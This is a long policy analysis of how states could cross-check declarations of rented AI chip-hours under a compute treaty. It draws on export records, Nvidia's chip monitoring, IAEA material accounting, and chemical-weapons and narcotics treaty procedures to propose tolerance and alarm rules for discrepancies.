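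The first four records leave 45,800 chips without a known user, but they don't identify B. Identifying B requires a payment, a contract or evidence from the customer, and even a payment may come from an intermediary. The method also depends on reliable records for the local customers. If A's companies claim 20,000 more chips than they use, the unexplained remainder shrinks to 25,800.

Chip sales records are likely to be accurate on prices and quantities because the sellers want to be paid. They are weaker on resale, since equipment often changes hands several times before a data center installs it. Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center to its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A treaty body would need each buyer's record as well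 as the chipmaker's.

An inventory of serial numbers can show which building holds the chips from a particular sale. On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance, but it hasn't disclosed how many it owns. A company-funded audit would be more convincing if somebody else could compare the serial numbers with suppliers' sales records and inspect a sample of the machines.

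The Shanghai rack was discovered through a loan. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered it as collateral for 96 million yuan, and the lender's filings included its serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database. Lenders' files can be unusually informative because a borrower wants to prove to its bank that it has valuable chips, even if it would prefer that export officials didn't know. These filings showed 72 chips, or about 157,000 chip-hours a quarter, but not how they had reached China. According to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to the site.

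**Electricity use.** An inspector can use a power meter to test whether a declared number of chips is plausible. Bridge Data Centres, an operator in Malaysia, reportedly told lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Megaspeed to another cloud provider, Zenlayer. At an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough for about 34,000 chips. If a company had already bought chips for capacity that was then reassigned, an inspector would want to know where it had put them instead. But a reservation doesn't show that any chips arrived, and a data center can use power for other equipment.

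An inspector can check that the chips exist and match their serial numbers, but would also have to look at customer contracts and billing records to find an undeclared rental. A visit gives evidence for only one day, so sales after that date need another check. Neither Megaspeed nor the US government has said publicly what the June 2025 inspection covered.

**Monitoring by the chipmaker.** Nvidia has the most direct way to monitor chips between inspections. On 30 November 2026, it said that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service verifies the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them. Nvidia will also continue to make physical checks after delivery.

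According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence runs a program on each server that reads activity data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, it also provides cryptographic evidence that the hardware is genuine. This could confirm the number and model of chips in a host's declaration, and perhaps whether they were working, but location data couldn't identify the renting state.

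Its coverage is still small. Even if all of the first 100,000 chips were B300s, they would equal only about 2 percent of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will take effect. It also hasn't disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Earlier in November, the company reportedly made participation a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This gives providers a good reason to comply if they need more chips, but they may care less about partner status once they have enough.

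Nvidia also has a stake in what its records show. It earns money from sales to these providers, and US prosecutors have subpoenaed it as a witness in their smuggling investigations. Its records would still be valuable because neither A nor B controls them. An agreement would need Nvidia's consent or a legal order to get the records, and a way to check them against deliveries and inspections.

A reported limit on sales to Chinese customers comes closer to recording who uses the chips. Nvidia told data center partners that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. The requirement applies only to future contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. To comply, a provider would have to know which customers are Chinese and how much they buy, which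 is much of the information a host needs for its declaration.

However, a share of services may mean a share of revenue instead of chip-hours, and the limit gives providers a reason to classify doubtful customers as non-Chinese. The limit would also allow a lot of Chinese use. If the share refers to chips, a provider with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, or 107 million chip-hours a quarter, and still meet Nvidia's limit.

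## How large a discrepancy could an agreement tolerate?

Even when both states declare a rental, their figures will probably differ a little, so an agreement needs a tolerance, the largest gap it accepts without further inquiry. If the tolerance is a percentage, even a small one can amount to a lot of compute. A trade statistician would consider a 5 percent gap excellent, but in the earlier example, where customers in state B rent about 100 million chip-hours a quarter from state A, it is 5 million chip-hours, enough to train a large AI model.

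### How much training fits in a gap?

An analyst can convert chip-hours into operations with a simple formula:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × useful operations per second

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, but training runs don't reach it. If the chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 40 percent of the peak, 5 million chip-hours supply about 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

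*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The table converts these limits and some other quantities into H100 chip-hours at the same assumed speed.

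| Quantity | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of B's rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts under the draft treaty | 10^22 | 6,900 | 0.007% |
| Ban starts under the draft treaty | 10^24 | 694,000 | 0.7% |
| Training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as estimated in the draft treaty | 4 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | 2.8% |
| A gap of 5 percent | 7.2 × 10^24 | 5 million | 5% |
| EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks | 10^25 | 6.9 million | 6.9% |
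| B's whole rental | 1.4 × 10^26 | 100 million | 100% |

A 5 percent tolerance would therefore leave room, between A and B alone, for seven training runs every quarter of the largest size the draft treaty allows. Their combined compute would be not far below the EU's figure. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly achieve around 50 percent of peak speed in training, and using that rate would raise the 5 percent gap to 8.9 × 10^24 operations. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, so the same gap could then hold 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

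A percentage also allows more hidden compute as rentals grow, so the same percentage would be far too loose for a large rental and needlessly strict for a small one. If Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, as analysts at ChinaTalk estimated, 5 percent is 109 million chip-hours a quarter, more than B's whole rental. For a pair of states with a rental of 1,000 chips, 5 percent is about 109,000 chip-hours, less than a sixth of the smallest run the draft treaty would ban.

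The conversion gives a worst case for the missing hours, which may instead come from a billing error or from B's companies running finished models. B could also train a forbidden model in hours that both states declare correctly, and this would not change the gap.

A percentage tolerance makes more sense for an agreement that only sets national ceilings. If B's ceiling is 120 million chip-hours, an error of 5 million is about 4 percent of the ceiling, which the parties might well accept. The same error is harder to accept if the agreement relies on the declarations to rule out a training run of a fixed size.

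### How nuclear inspectors treat measurement error

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" (MUF) as the difference between the amount that should be in a facility according to its books and the amount found by measuring it. The formula is

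MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

where

- PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period;
- X is everything added during the period;
- Y is everything removed;
- PE is the measured stock at the end.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 60 and ends with 88, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kilograms. Somebody may have taken the plutonium, but it may also be stuck in a pipe, or the difference may be a measurement error.

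The IAEA treats countable items differently from bulk material such as powders and liquids. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem to investigate. In a plant that processes bulk material, some MUF is normal. Inspectors combine the uncertainties of all the measurements to get the standard error of MUF, σMUF. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of results will fall within one standard error of the true value.

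A similar distinction applies to compute. Chips are countable items, so a state that lists 45,800 chips when its partner lists 45,000 has a discrepancy of 800 chips to explain, whatever the percentage. Chip-hours are closer to bulk material, because they depend on clocks, failures and billing rules. An agreement could therefore set a tolerance near zero for the number of dedicated chips and a larger one for chip-hours.

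The gap between A's and B's declarations is most like what the IAEA calls a shipper/receiver difference, the amount the sender states minus the amount the receiver measures. The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts across borders, and twice a year it sends states the results and asks for any information it needs to follow up. States use a code in their reports to show whether they measured a batch themselves or took the figure from elsewhere, similar to the field in the suggested compute declaration that gives the source of the hours.

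Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have to detect the loss of this amount at a plant of any size, even though it is a much smaller share of the material at a large plant than at a small one.

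Inspectors also need to detect a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that this takes one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (2005), the agency usually aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. It can allow more time in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

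### A plant too large for its measurements

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed to separate plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, could not meet the 8-kilogram goal through measurement alone. Lyman, a critic of current safeguards who works at the Union of Concerned Scientists, draws on a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to report that measurement errors at such plants were typically around 1 percent. Eight kilograms is only about 0.1 percent of the plutonium that would pass through Rokkasho in a year, so a 1 percent error is about ten times the goal.

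Miller calculated the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

where

- E is the smallest detectable loss;
- σ is the relative measurement error;
- A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two inventories.

The factor of 3.29 comes from two requirements. Inspectors who want false alarms in only 5 percent of periods have to set the alarm at about 1.645 standard errors. A loss of exactly that size would trigger it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the measured loss as to raise it. To trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time, the loss must be 1.645 standard errors larger.

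With an error of 1 percent and one inventory a year, Miller's result for Rokkasho was 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. With monthly inventories, the formula would give 20.5 kilograms, and with one every ten days, 6.7 kilograms. The formula makes frequent inventories look better than they are because it leaves out the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant each time. Someone who took a little in every period could also stay below the alarm threshold each time.

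The IAEA and Japan therefore added other safeguards:

- instruments that monitor the liquid in 92 tanks;
- neutron detectors that estimate how much plutonium is in the process equipment;
- samples every ten days, with a laboratory on the site to analyze them;
- about 70 surveillance camera systems;
- inspectors who are present at all times when the plant is running.

Cameras make it harder to carry plutonium out unseen, though they don't make measurements of it more accurate. The system was expensive. In its early years, laboratory results often arrived slowly, and inspectors still had to process much of the data themselves. It also took a long time to design. According to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a paper from the plant's operator, nobody had a model for safeguarding such a large plant when talks with the IAEA began in 1988. An international forum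 spent the next four years producing recommendations.

The operator and inspectors also studied whether they could share instruments. Each meter would send its signal to both, and a check would confirm that nobody had altered the inspectors' copy. A cloud provider's telemetry could work the same way. Sharing would be much cheaper than installing a second set of meters, but any error in a meter would appear in both copies.

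Lyman also describes a dispute over what the IAEA's goal should be. The agency couldn't detect the loss of 8 kilograms at large plants, so for a time it used a looser standard based on what its measurements could achieve. Some saw the later decision to drop that standard as a move to stricter accounting, but Lyman suspects that it helped to conceal how poor the measurements were. For compute, the parties could avoid this dispute by publishing both the amount they want to be able to detect and the amount they can detect.

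### An alarm for compute

Suppose A's declarations have a standard error of 2 percent and B's have one of 3 percent. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap, s, is

s = √(2² + 3²) = √13 = 3.6 percent

For 100 million chip-hours, s is 3.6 million. The table shows what happens if a gap of more than two or three standard errors triggers an inquiry. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that every pair of states has the same percentage errors, and that 400 pairs declare rentals every quarter, for instance 20 hosts that each rent to 20 other states.

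| | Two standard errors | Three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that triggers the alarm for B's rental | 7.2 million chip-hours | 10.8 million chip-hours |
| Operations that a gap just below the alarm could supply | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| False alarms per quarter among 400 honest pairs | 18 | 1.1 |
| Omission that triggers the alarm 95 percent of the time | 13.1 million chip-hours | 16.7 million chip-hours |

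About half of the false alarms would be cases where the renting state's figure is higher.

An alarm set at three standard errors would almost never flag an honest pair, but a gap just below that threshold could supply 1.6 × 10^25 operations, 16 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. If B left out exactly 5 million chip-hours, the chance of triggering this alarm would be only about 5 percent, compared with 27 percent for an alarm set at two standard errors.

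Lowering the threshold catches more omissions but produces many more false alarms. Suppose that two of the 400 pairs each conceal 13.1 million chip-hours from a rental the size of B's. A threshold of two standard errors would almost certainly catch at least one and probably both, but only about one alarm in ten would be real. A threshold of three would catch each about 74 percent of the time, and more than half of the alarms would be real.

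Lyman argues that nuclear safeguards should accept more false alarms to catch more diversions, just as passengers accept extra searches at airports. This argument has some force for compute if the stakes are as high as a treaty's supporters believe. But an airport search takes minutes, while the burden of a compute alarm depends on the response it requires. Eighteen false alarms a quarter is manageable if an official only has to ask both states to check for a mistake, but states would soon stop cooperating if every alarm led to an inspection of a foreign data center.

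The results also depend heavily on the assumed errors. The next table keeps the alarm at three standard errors and B's rental at 100 million chip-hours.

| A's error | B's error | Standard error of the gap | Gap that triggers the alarm | Operations just below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.36% | 1.1 million | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 2% | 3% | 3.6% | 10.8 million | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 15% | 18% | 54 million | 7.8 × 10^25 |

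Even the most accurate pair in the table couldn't reliably rule out a banned run under the draft treaty. By Miller's formula, detecting 10^24 operations in B's rental would require a combined error of about 0.2 percent. The IAEA expects that level of accuracy from uranium enrichment plants, but no one has shown that two governments can achieve it for compute. Detecting 10^25 operations would require a combined error of about 2.1 percent, which seems much more realistic if both states use the same definitions.

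None of these alarms would work if one state declared reserved hours and the other declared working hours. The resulting gap of 40 million chip-hours is 11 standard errors, so the alarms would sound every quarter even if both states reported accurately.

Quarterly comparisons are also too slow to stop a violation, though they could help to prove one afterwards. If B's companies ran all 45,800 chips at once, they would use 10.8 million chip-hours in about ten days. A run that began on the first day of the quarter would finish more than two months before either state submitted its figures.

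Monthly declarations would help somewhat. If the same percentage errors applied each month and were independent, an alarm set at three standard errors would sound at a monthly discrepancy of 3.6 million chip-hours, or about 5.2 × 10^24 operations. The standard error for the whole quarter would fall from 3.6 million to 2.1 million chip-hours, because some monthly errors would cancel. But if the same faulty meter caused the error every month, more frequent reports would not make the quarterly total more accurate.

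### When the errors are related

A's and B's errors may not be independent, especially if B's customers take their figures from A's provider. The formula then becomes

s² = a² + b² − 2rab

where

- a is A's standard error;
- b is B's standard error;
- r is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 to 1.

The standard error of the gap falls from 3.6 to 2.6 percent with a correlation of 0.5, and to 1 percent with a perfect correlation. The declarations then agree more closely, though neither is more accurate.

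The gaps between two states' figures may be tiny only because both figures came from the same invoice. An analyst should therefore estimate the errors only from rentals where the customer kept its own record, which might be a small minority. Otherwise, two years of tiny gaps could lead the analyst to conclude wrongly that both states measure well and to lower the alarm threshold.

Errors can also be correlated across pairs. Suppose one cloud provider serves customers from 30 states and a software update makes it overstate every customer's hours by 15 percent. All 30 pairs might trigger the alarm in the same quarter. The long-run average could still be one false alarm a quarter, but the alarms would come in bursts. When many pairs trigger the alarm together, officials should check for a common provider before they suspect the governments of cheating.

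### Small gaps that add up

B could leave a little compute out of its declarations each quarter and stay below the alarm threshold indefinitely. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent protracted diversion, and looks for it by adding up material unaccounted for (MUF) and shipper/receiver differences over several periods.

For compute, this works because independent errors partly cancel. Over n quarters, the standard error of the total gap is √n times that for one quarter, while an omission that B repeats every quarter adds up to n times its quarterly size. The table shows the result if B leaves out 5 million of its 100 million chip-hours each quarter.

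| Quarters | Total B has left out | Alarm for the total, at three standard errors | Operations left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 10.8 million | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 10 million | 15.3 million | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 20 million | 21.6 million | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 25 million | 24.2 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 40 million | 30.6 million | 5.8 × 10^25 |

B's accumulated omission exceeds the alarm threshold in the fifth quarter, but because of random errors, the chance of detecting it then is only slightly above even. By the eighth quarter the chance is 82 percent. The cumulative test catches an omission that B could otherwise repeat for years, but B may have trained several large models by then.

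A constant honest error adds up in the same way. If A and B differ by 4 million chip-hours every quarter because they treat repairs differently, the total passes the alarm threshold in the eighth quarter. The states would then have to find the cause, which is useful, but the alarm alone wouldn't show whether it was a mistake or concealment.

Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how large such a total can become. In January 2003, according to Lyman, Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have received since it began operating in 1977. This was nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium it had handled, or about 25 significant quantities. A few months later, Japan attributed 147 kilograms to waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

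At a plutonium fuel plant on the same site, the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The likely cause was powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments that measured it had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, so inspectors couldn't rule out a diversion. The operator spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and in 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

A discrepancy can also reveal a serious problem other than cheating. At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed part of the building. Several safety instruments had failed, and the first sign of the leak was an unusual shipper/receiver difference in March 2005, about eight months after it began. That was far too late to meet a goal of detecting losses within a month.

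A running total for compute should use corrected figures. Otherwise, a gap of 33 million chip-hours caused by invoices arriving a month late would stay in the total until the rental ended, perhaps three years later. The IAEA requires every correction to identify the entry it changes, and the revision field in the suggested compute declaration could do the same.

### Splitting rentals among many hosts

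B could also spread its rentals over several hosts. Suppose its customers rent 4 million chip-hours from each of 25 states, still 100 million in total. With the same percentage errors, the alarm threshold for each pair is 433,000 chip-hours. If B stays just below that threshold with every host, it can leave out 10.8 million chip-hours in total, the same as with a single host.

Splitting makes B easier to catch if someone also adds up its gaps. If all the errors are independent, the total has a standard error of only 721,000 chip-hours, so an omission of 10.8 million is 15 times as large. But B's errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the same customers and officials would produce all 25 declarations. If B has the same 3 percent error in each of them, the standard error of the total is 3.0 million and the alarm threshold is 9.1 million, which is still slightly better than testing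 each pair separately.

Splitting is much more useful to B if the tolerance is a fixed amount for each pair. Suppose the agreement ignores gaps below 694,000 chip-hours, enough for a run of 10^24 operations. With 25 hosts, B could leave out 17.4 million chip-hours, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, without exceeding the tolerance anywhere. A fixed limit should therefore apply to each renting state's total, not to each pair.

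Chips scattered over 25 countries might still be usable for one large training run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, to test whether verification would still work, and it may prove too pessimistic. But the parties would be unwise to rely on such training remaining inefficient, because many companies have good commercial reasons to improve it.

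### Four rules compared

The next table applies three simple rules to rentals of different sizes, again with errors of 2 and 3 percent. The fixed quantity is 6.9 million chip-hours, enough for 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Gap accepted for a rental of 2 million chip-hours | For 100 million | For 1 billion | Honest pairs flagged each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage (5%) | 100,000 | 5 million | 50 million | 17% at every size |
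| Fixed quantity (10^25 operations) | Any gap, since the whole rental is smaller | 6.9 million | 6.9 million | None, 5% and 85% |
| Statistical alarm (three standard errors) | 216,000 | 10.8 million | 108 million | 0.3% at every size |

The fixed 5 percent tolerance performs badly. It accepts a discrepancy of up to 7.2 × 10^25 operations in the largest rental, but it also flags about 66 of 400 honest pairs every quarter, because 5 percent is less than one and a half standard errors. Its main advantage is that anyone can apply it before the parties know how large the errors are.

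A limit set as a fixed quantity is based on how much compute would be dangerous, but it doesn't account for how accurately the states can measure. For the largest rental, random errors alone would trigger an alarm in 85 percent of quarters, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

The statistical alarm threshold keeps false alarms rare for rentals of every size, but the discrepancy it accepts grows with the rental. It also lets a state hide more when its records are less accurate. If B's error rose from 3 to 10 percent, the threshold for its 100 million chip-hours would increase from 10.8 million to 30.6 million, and B could hide almost three times as much. The agreement would have to set a maximum error for each state instead of adjusting the threshold to the accuracy of that state's records.

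A combination could work better. The rule below is a suggestion and doesn't come from any treaty or published proposal:

- A quarterly gap above three standard errors triggers an inquiry.
- So does the sum of a renting state's gaps with all its hosts over the past four quarters, if it exceeds three standard errors of that sum.
- If a gap below the alarm could still supply more than an agreed number of operations, the pair must provide additional evidence every quarter, whatever its gap.

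The four-quarter limit halves what B could conceal in a year. With only the quarterly alarm, B could stay just below 10.8 million chip-hours each quarter and leave out 43.3 million over the year, or 6.2 × 10^25 operations. With the four-quarter limit, it would have to stay below 21.6 million, or 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Adding this limit would cause a few more false alarms, but still only about one or two per quarter if the 400 pairs involve a few dozen renting states.

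The requirement for additional evidence applies the lesson of Rokkasho, that inspectors need other evidence when measurements can't detect the quantity that matters. If the agreed number is 10^25 operations, declarations alone would be enough for rentals of up to 64 million chip-hours a quarter, or about 29,000 H100s. If it is 10^24, the limit would be about 2,900 H100s. Larger rentals would need further checks, such as an inventory of serial numbers or direct monitoring of what the chips do. B's rental of 45,800 chips would need these checks in either case.

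With the assumed errors, comparing totals could reliably expose an omission of about a sixth of B's rental within one quarter, and smaller omissions if B repeated them. This would be quite useful for enforcing national ceilings, but not enough to enforce a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, whichever alarm was chosen.

### Measuring the errors first

The figures of 2 and 3 percent are assumptions, and nobody has measured how accurately a host or renting state would count chip-hours. They are also optimistic by the standards of services trade. The IAEA based the errors it expects at different kinds of plant on operating experience, and it regularly updates its target values for individual measurements as techniques improve. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs for verifying AI agreements, and a pilot for paired declarations could begin with a few willing companies in two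 friendly states.

The pilot would need some rentals whose chip-hours are already known, because comparing the two states' declarations would reveal only the gap and not which state was wrong. The IAEA does something similar when it gives a plant's operator a reference sample and checks the operator's measurement of it. The pilot could rent 1,000 chips for 300 hours through an ordinary customer and see whether both governments declared 300,000 chip-hours. It should include some awkward cases, such as a shared chip, a failed server and a rental through an intermediary.

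About 50 independent rentals would be enough to estimate the standard error to within roughly 10 percent of its value. Testing the false-alarm rate at three standard errors would take far more, because honest rentals should exceed that level only about once in 370 cases. That figure assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and real mistakes probably don't. An official who leaves out a data center or misplaces a decimal point can create an enormous gap, and even a few such mistakes would make false alarms much more common than calculated. The parties should therefore start with provisional alarm levels and adjust them after a year or two of declarations.

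## What should happen when the declarations disagree?

When a gap exceeds the tolerance, someone has to find the cause, and until then both states' accounts need a figure. Governments already face this problem under three sets of treaties, which require two states to record the same transfer of a dangerous chemical, a narcotic drug or an emission credit.

### Chemicals that could become weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare each year how much of certain chemicals they exported to, and imported from, each other member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, compares the two states' declarations. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of mismatch. Either one state declares more than a threshold amount and its partner declares nothing, or both declare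 the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry often makes in large quantities, and ranges from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.

Most of these records don't match. OPCW (2025) reports discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold that states declared for 2023, or 70 percent. The Stimson Center counted 581 discrepancies in the 817 transfers declared for 2019, or 71 percent. The OPCW writes to states about their discrepancies every year, but its letters have apparently done little to prevent new ones.

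The percentage probably overstates the number of mistakes, because one shipment can cause several discrepancies. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives the example of a state that exports 58 tonnes of a mixture. The importing state declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The total weights agree, but the OPCW's comparison shows three discrepancies.

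States explain discrepancies on a reply form that lists possible causes. In another OPCW example, state A declares 55 tonnes of exports to state B, and B declares 20 tonnes of imports. State A checks its records and finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. It corrects its figure to 35 tonnes, and the OPCW drops the case because the remaining 15-tonne difference is below the threshold.

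A state that finds no error can answer "not identified", which confirms its original figure. If both states give this answer, the form offers no further step. The treaty also lets a state request a challenge inspection of another member, but none did in 2024. OPCW reports that it keeps following up on discrepancies but doesn't give the number resolved. The indicators in OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) mainly measure speed. Staff processed 99.8 percent of industry declarations and related notices within 30 days, but this doesn't mean that the declarations matched.

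The treaty is stricter about Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents. Both states must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, then declare it afterwards. Of the 29 transfers in the declarations for 2023, both states had notified and declared 28, and only the receiving state had reported the other. This is a much better result, but advance notice isn't the only reason, because a few dozen closely supervised shipments are far easier to track than the roughly 580,000 tonnes of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that states traded.

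### Drugs and emission credits

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs goes further and requires both governments to approve a shipment before it leaves. The importing government issues a certificate for a stated quantity, which the exporting government must see before it authorizes the export. The exporting government sends the importing government a copy of its authorization. When the drugs arrive, the importing government returns the authorization with a note of the quantity it received.

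Governments also file annual estimates of the drugs their countries need, and exporting countries must not authorize shipments that would push a country's imports above its estimate. A compute agreement with national ceilings would need something similar. If the renting state had to approve each large rental, it could refuse any that would put it over its ceiling.

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them toward its own climate target. The selling country adds the same amount back to its own emissions so that the cut doesn't count twice. The national compute account uses the same kind of double entry.

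The selling country authorizes the credits in advance, but the two countries' records are compared only after they report. According to the Carbon Market Institute's *Article 6.2 Factsheet* (2024), a database automatically checks for inconsistencies, and the country concerned works with the treaty's secretariat to fix them. Meanwhile, countries are asked not to use the affected credits toward their targets, a sensible provisional rule but only a request.

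Carbon Market Watch's *What the first Article 6.2 review tells us about transparency and accountability* (2026) describes how expert reviewers also check each country's report against those of its partners. Countries had published only 20 initial reports by then, too few to show how often their records will disagree. The UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat, gives reviewers training material on identifying "significant and persistent" inconsistencies. A compute agreement could use the same standard to avoid treating one late invoice like a repeated omission.

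### Should states match rentals in advance?

Comparing declarations afterwards is easier at first than approving rentals in advance. Companies can rent chips without waiting for a government, and officials only have to investigate the entries that disagree. But if 70 percent disagree, investigating them may take more work than approving the rentals would have. Two governments have something to check for each of the 567 chemical discrepancies.

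Collecting the data also takes work. Britain's authority contacts about 350 organizations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The OPCW's verification program had 71 posts in 2024, though its staff do much more than compare trade figures. The OPCW paused work on modernizing its verification analytics system that year because it was short of staff.

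Matching declarations in advance would expose a disagreement before the customer had used any chips. This would be impractical for small rentals, such as one chip for an afternoon, but large rentals are few enough to check. All the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could supply about 35 billion H100-equivalent hours a quarter. Even if foreign customers rented every chip, there could be no more than 35,000 rentals of at least 1 million hours each in a quarter.

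The main drawback is delay. If 45,800 chips sat idle for five days while two governments checked a contract, the provider would lose 5.5 million chip-hours, or about $11 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The renting state could also pressure a company or the host by delaying its approval.

An agreement could avoid the idle time by letting the rental start immediately but counting its hours against the host until the renting state confirms it. A host near its ceiling would then have a strong reason to ask customers for confirmation. A host far below its ceiling might not ask, so the agreement would still need a deadline after which the hours also counted against the renting state.

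Advance matching can't establish how many hours the customer will use the chips. For a similar reason, drug officials record the quantity that arrives. The best arrangement for compute would probably be to match large contracts in advance and compare the hours of all rentals afterwards.

Contracts also change. Article 6 lets countries change an authorization under terms they set in advance, but the change must not cause double counting, according to Climate & Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024). If a customer gives up half its chips mid-quarter, both states should likewise record the change from the same hour.

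### A procedure for compute

The timetable below is a suggestion and doesn't come from any treaty or published proposal. It assumes that the agreement has a small secretariat.

| Days after the quarter ends | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 | Both states submit sealed declarations |
| 31 | The secretariat opens them, and software matches the entries |
| 35 | The secretariat sends both states a list of gaps above the tolerance |
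| 65 | Each state corrects its figure, explains the gap or confirms its figure |
| 66 | Inspectors take over the gaps that remain |
| 125 | A panel sets the final figure |

This is much faster than the chemical system. A state that exported a chemical in January 2023 didn't have to declare it until about the end of March 2024, nearly 15 months later. The procedure would still be too slow to stop a violation, so it can only correct the accounts and establish who broke the rules.

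**Sealed submission.** If B sees A's declaration first, B can limit its own to the rentals A revealed. The two declarations will match, but B's adds no information. To prevent this, each state could encrypt its file and publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If the state later changed even one number, the hash would no longer match. The file should include a long random number. Otherwise, someone could guess likely declarations and calculate their hashes until one matched.

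The secretariat should open a pair's declarations only when it has both. Late filing would be a problem, since only 76 of the 102 states that submitted annual chemical declarations in 2024 met the deadline. If a state still hasn't filed after a short extension, the secretariat could treat its declaration as empty and open its partner's.

Sealing the declarations means that parties who want to deceive have to plan it before they file. It doesn't stop a customer from copying its provider's invoice, or two governments from privately agreeing on a false figure.

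**Queries and corrections.** The chemical reply form would need few changes for compute. The table adapts some of the causes listed on the form, and its compute examples are suggestions.

| Cause | Example for chemicals | Example for compute | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting error | One state reads 1,500 tonnes as one and a half | One state omits three zeros | It corrects its figure |
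| Wrong identification | Part of a shipment was another chemical | The customer rented B200s, not H100s | The state corrects both lines |
| Wrong quantity | A state counts the whole weight of a mixture | A state counts a shared chip as several chips | It corrects its figure |
| Timing | A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | One state uses the invoice date | The secretariat moves the hours to the right quarter |
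| Different minimums | One state counts weaker mixtures than the other | One state counts smaller rentals than the other | The secretariat removes the difference from the gap |
| Not identified | Both states find no error | Both states find no error | Inspectors investigate |

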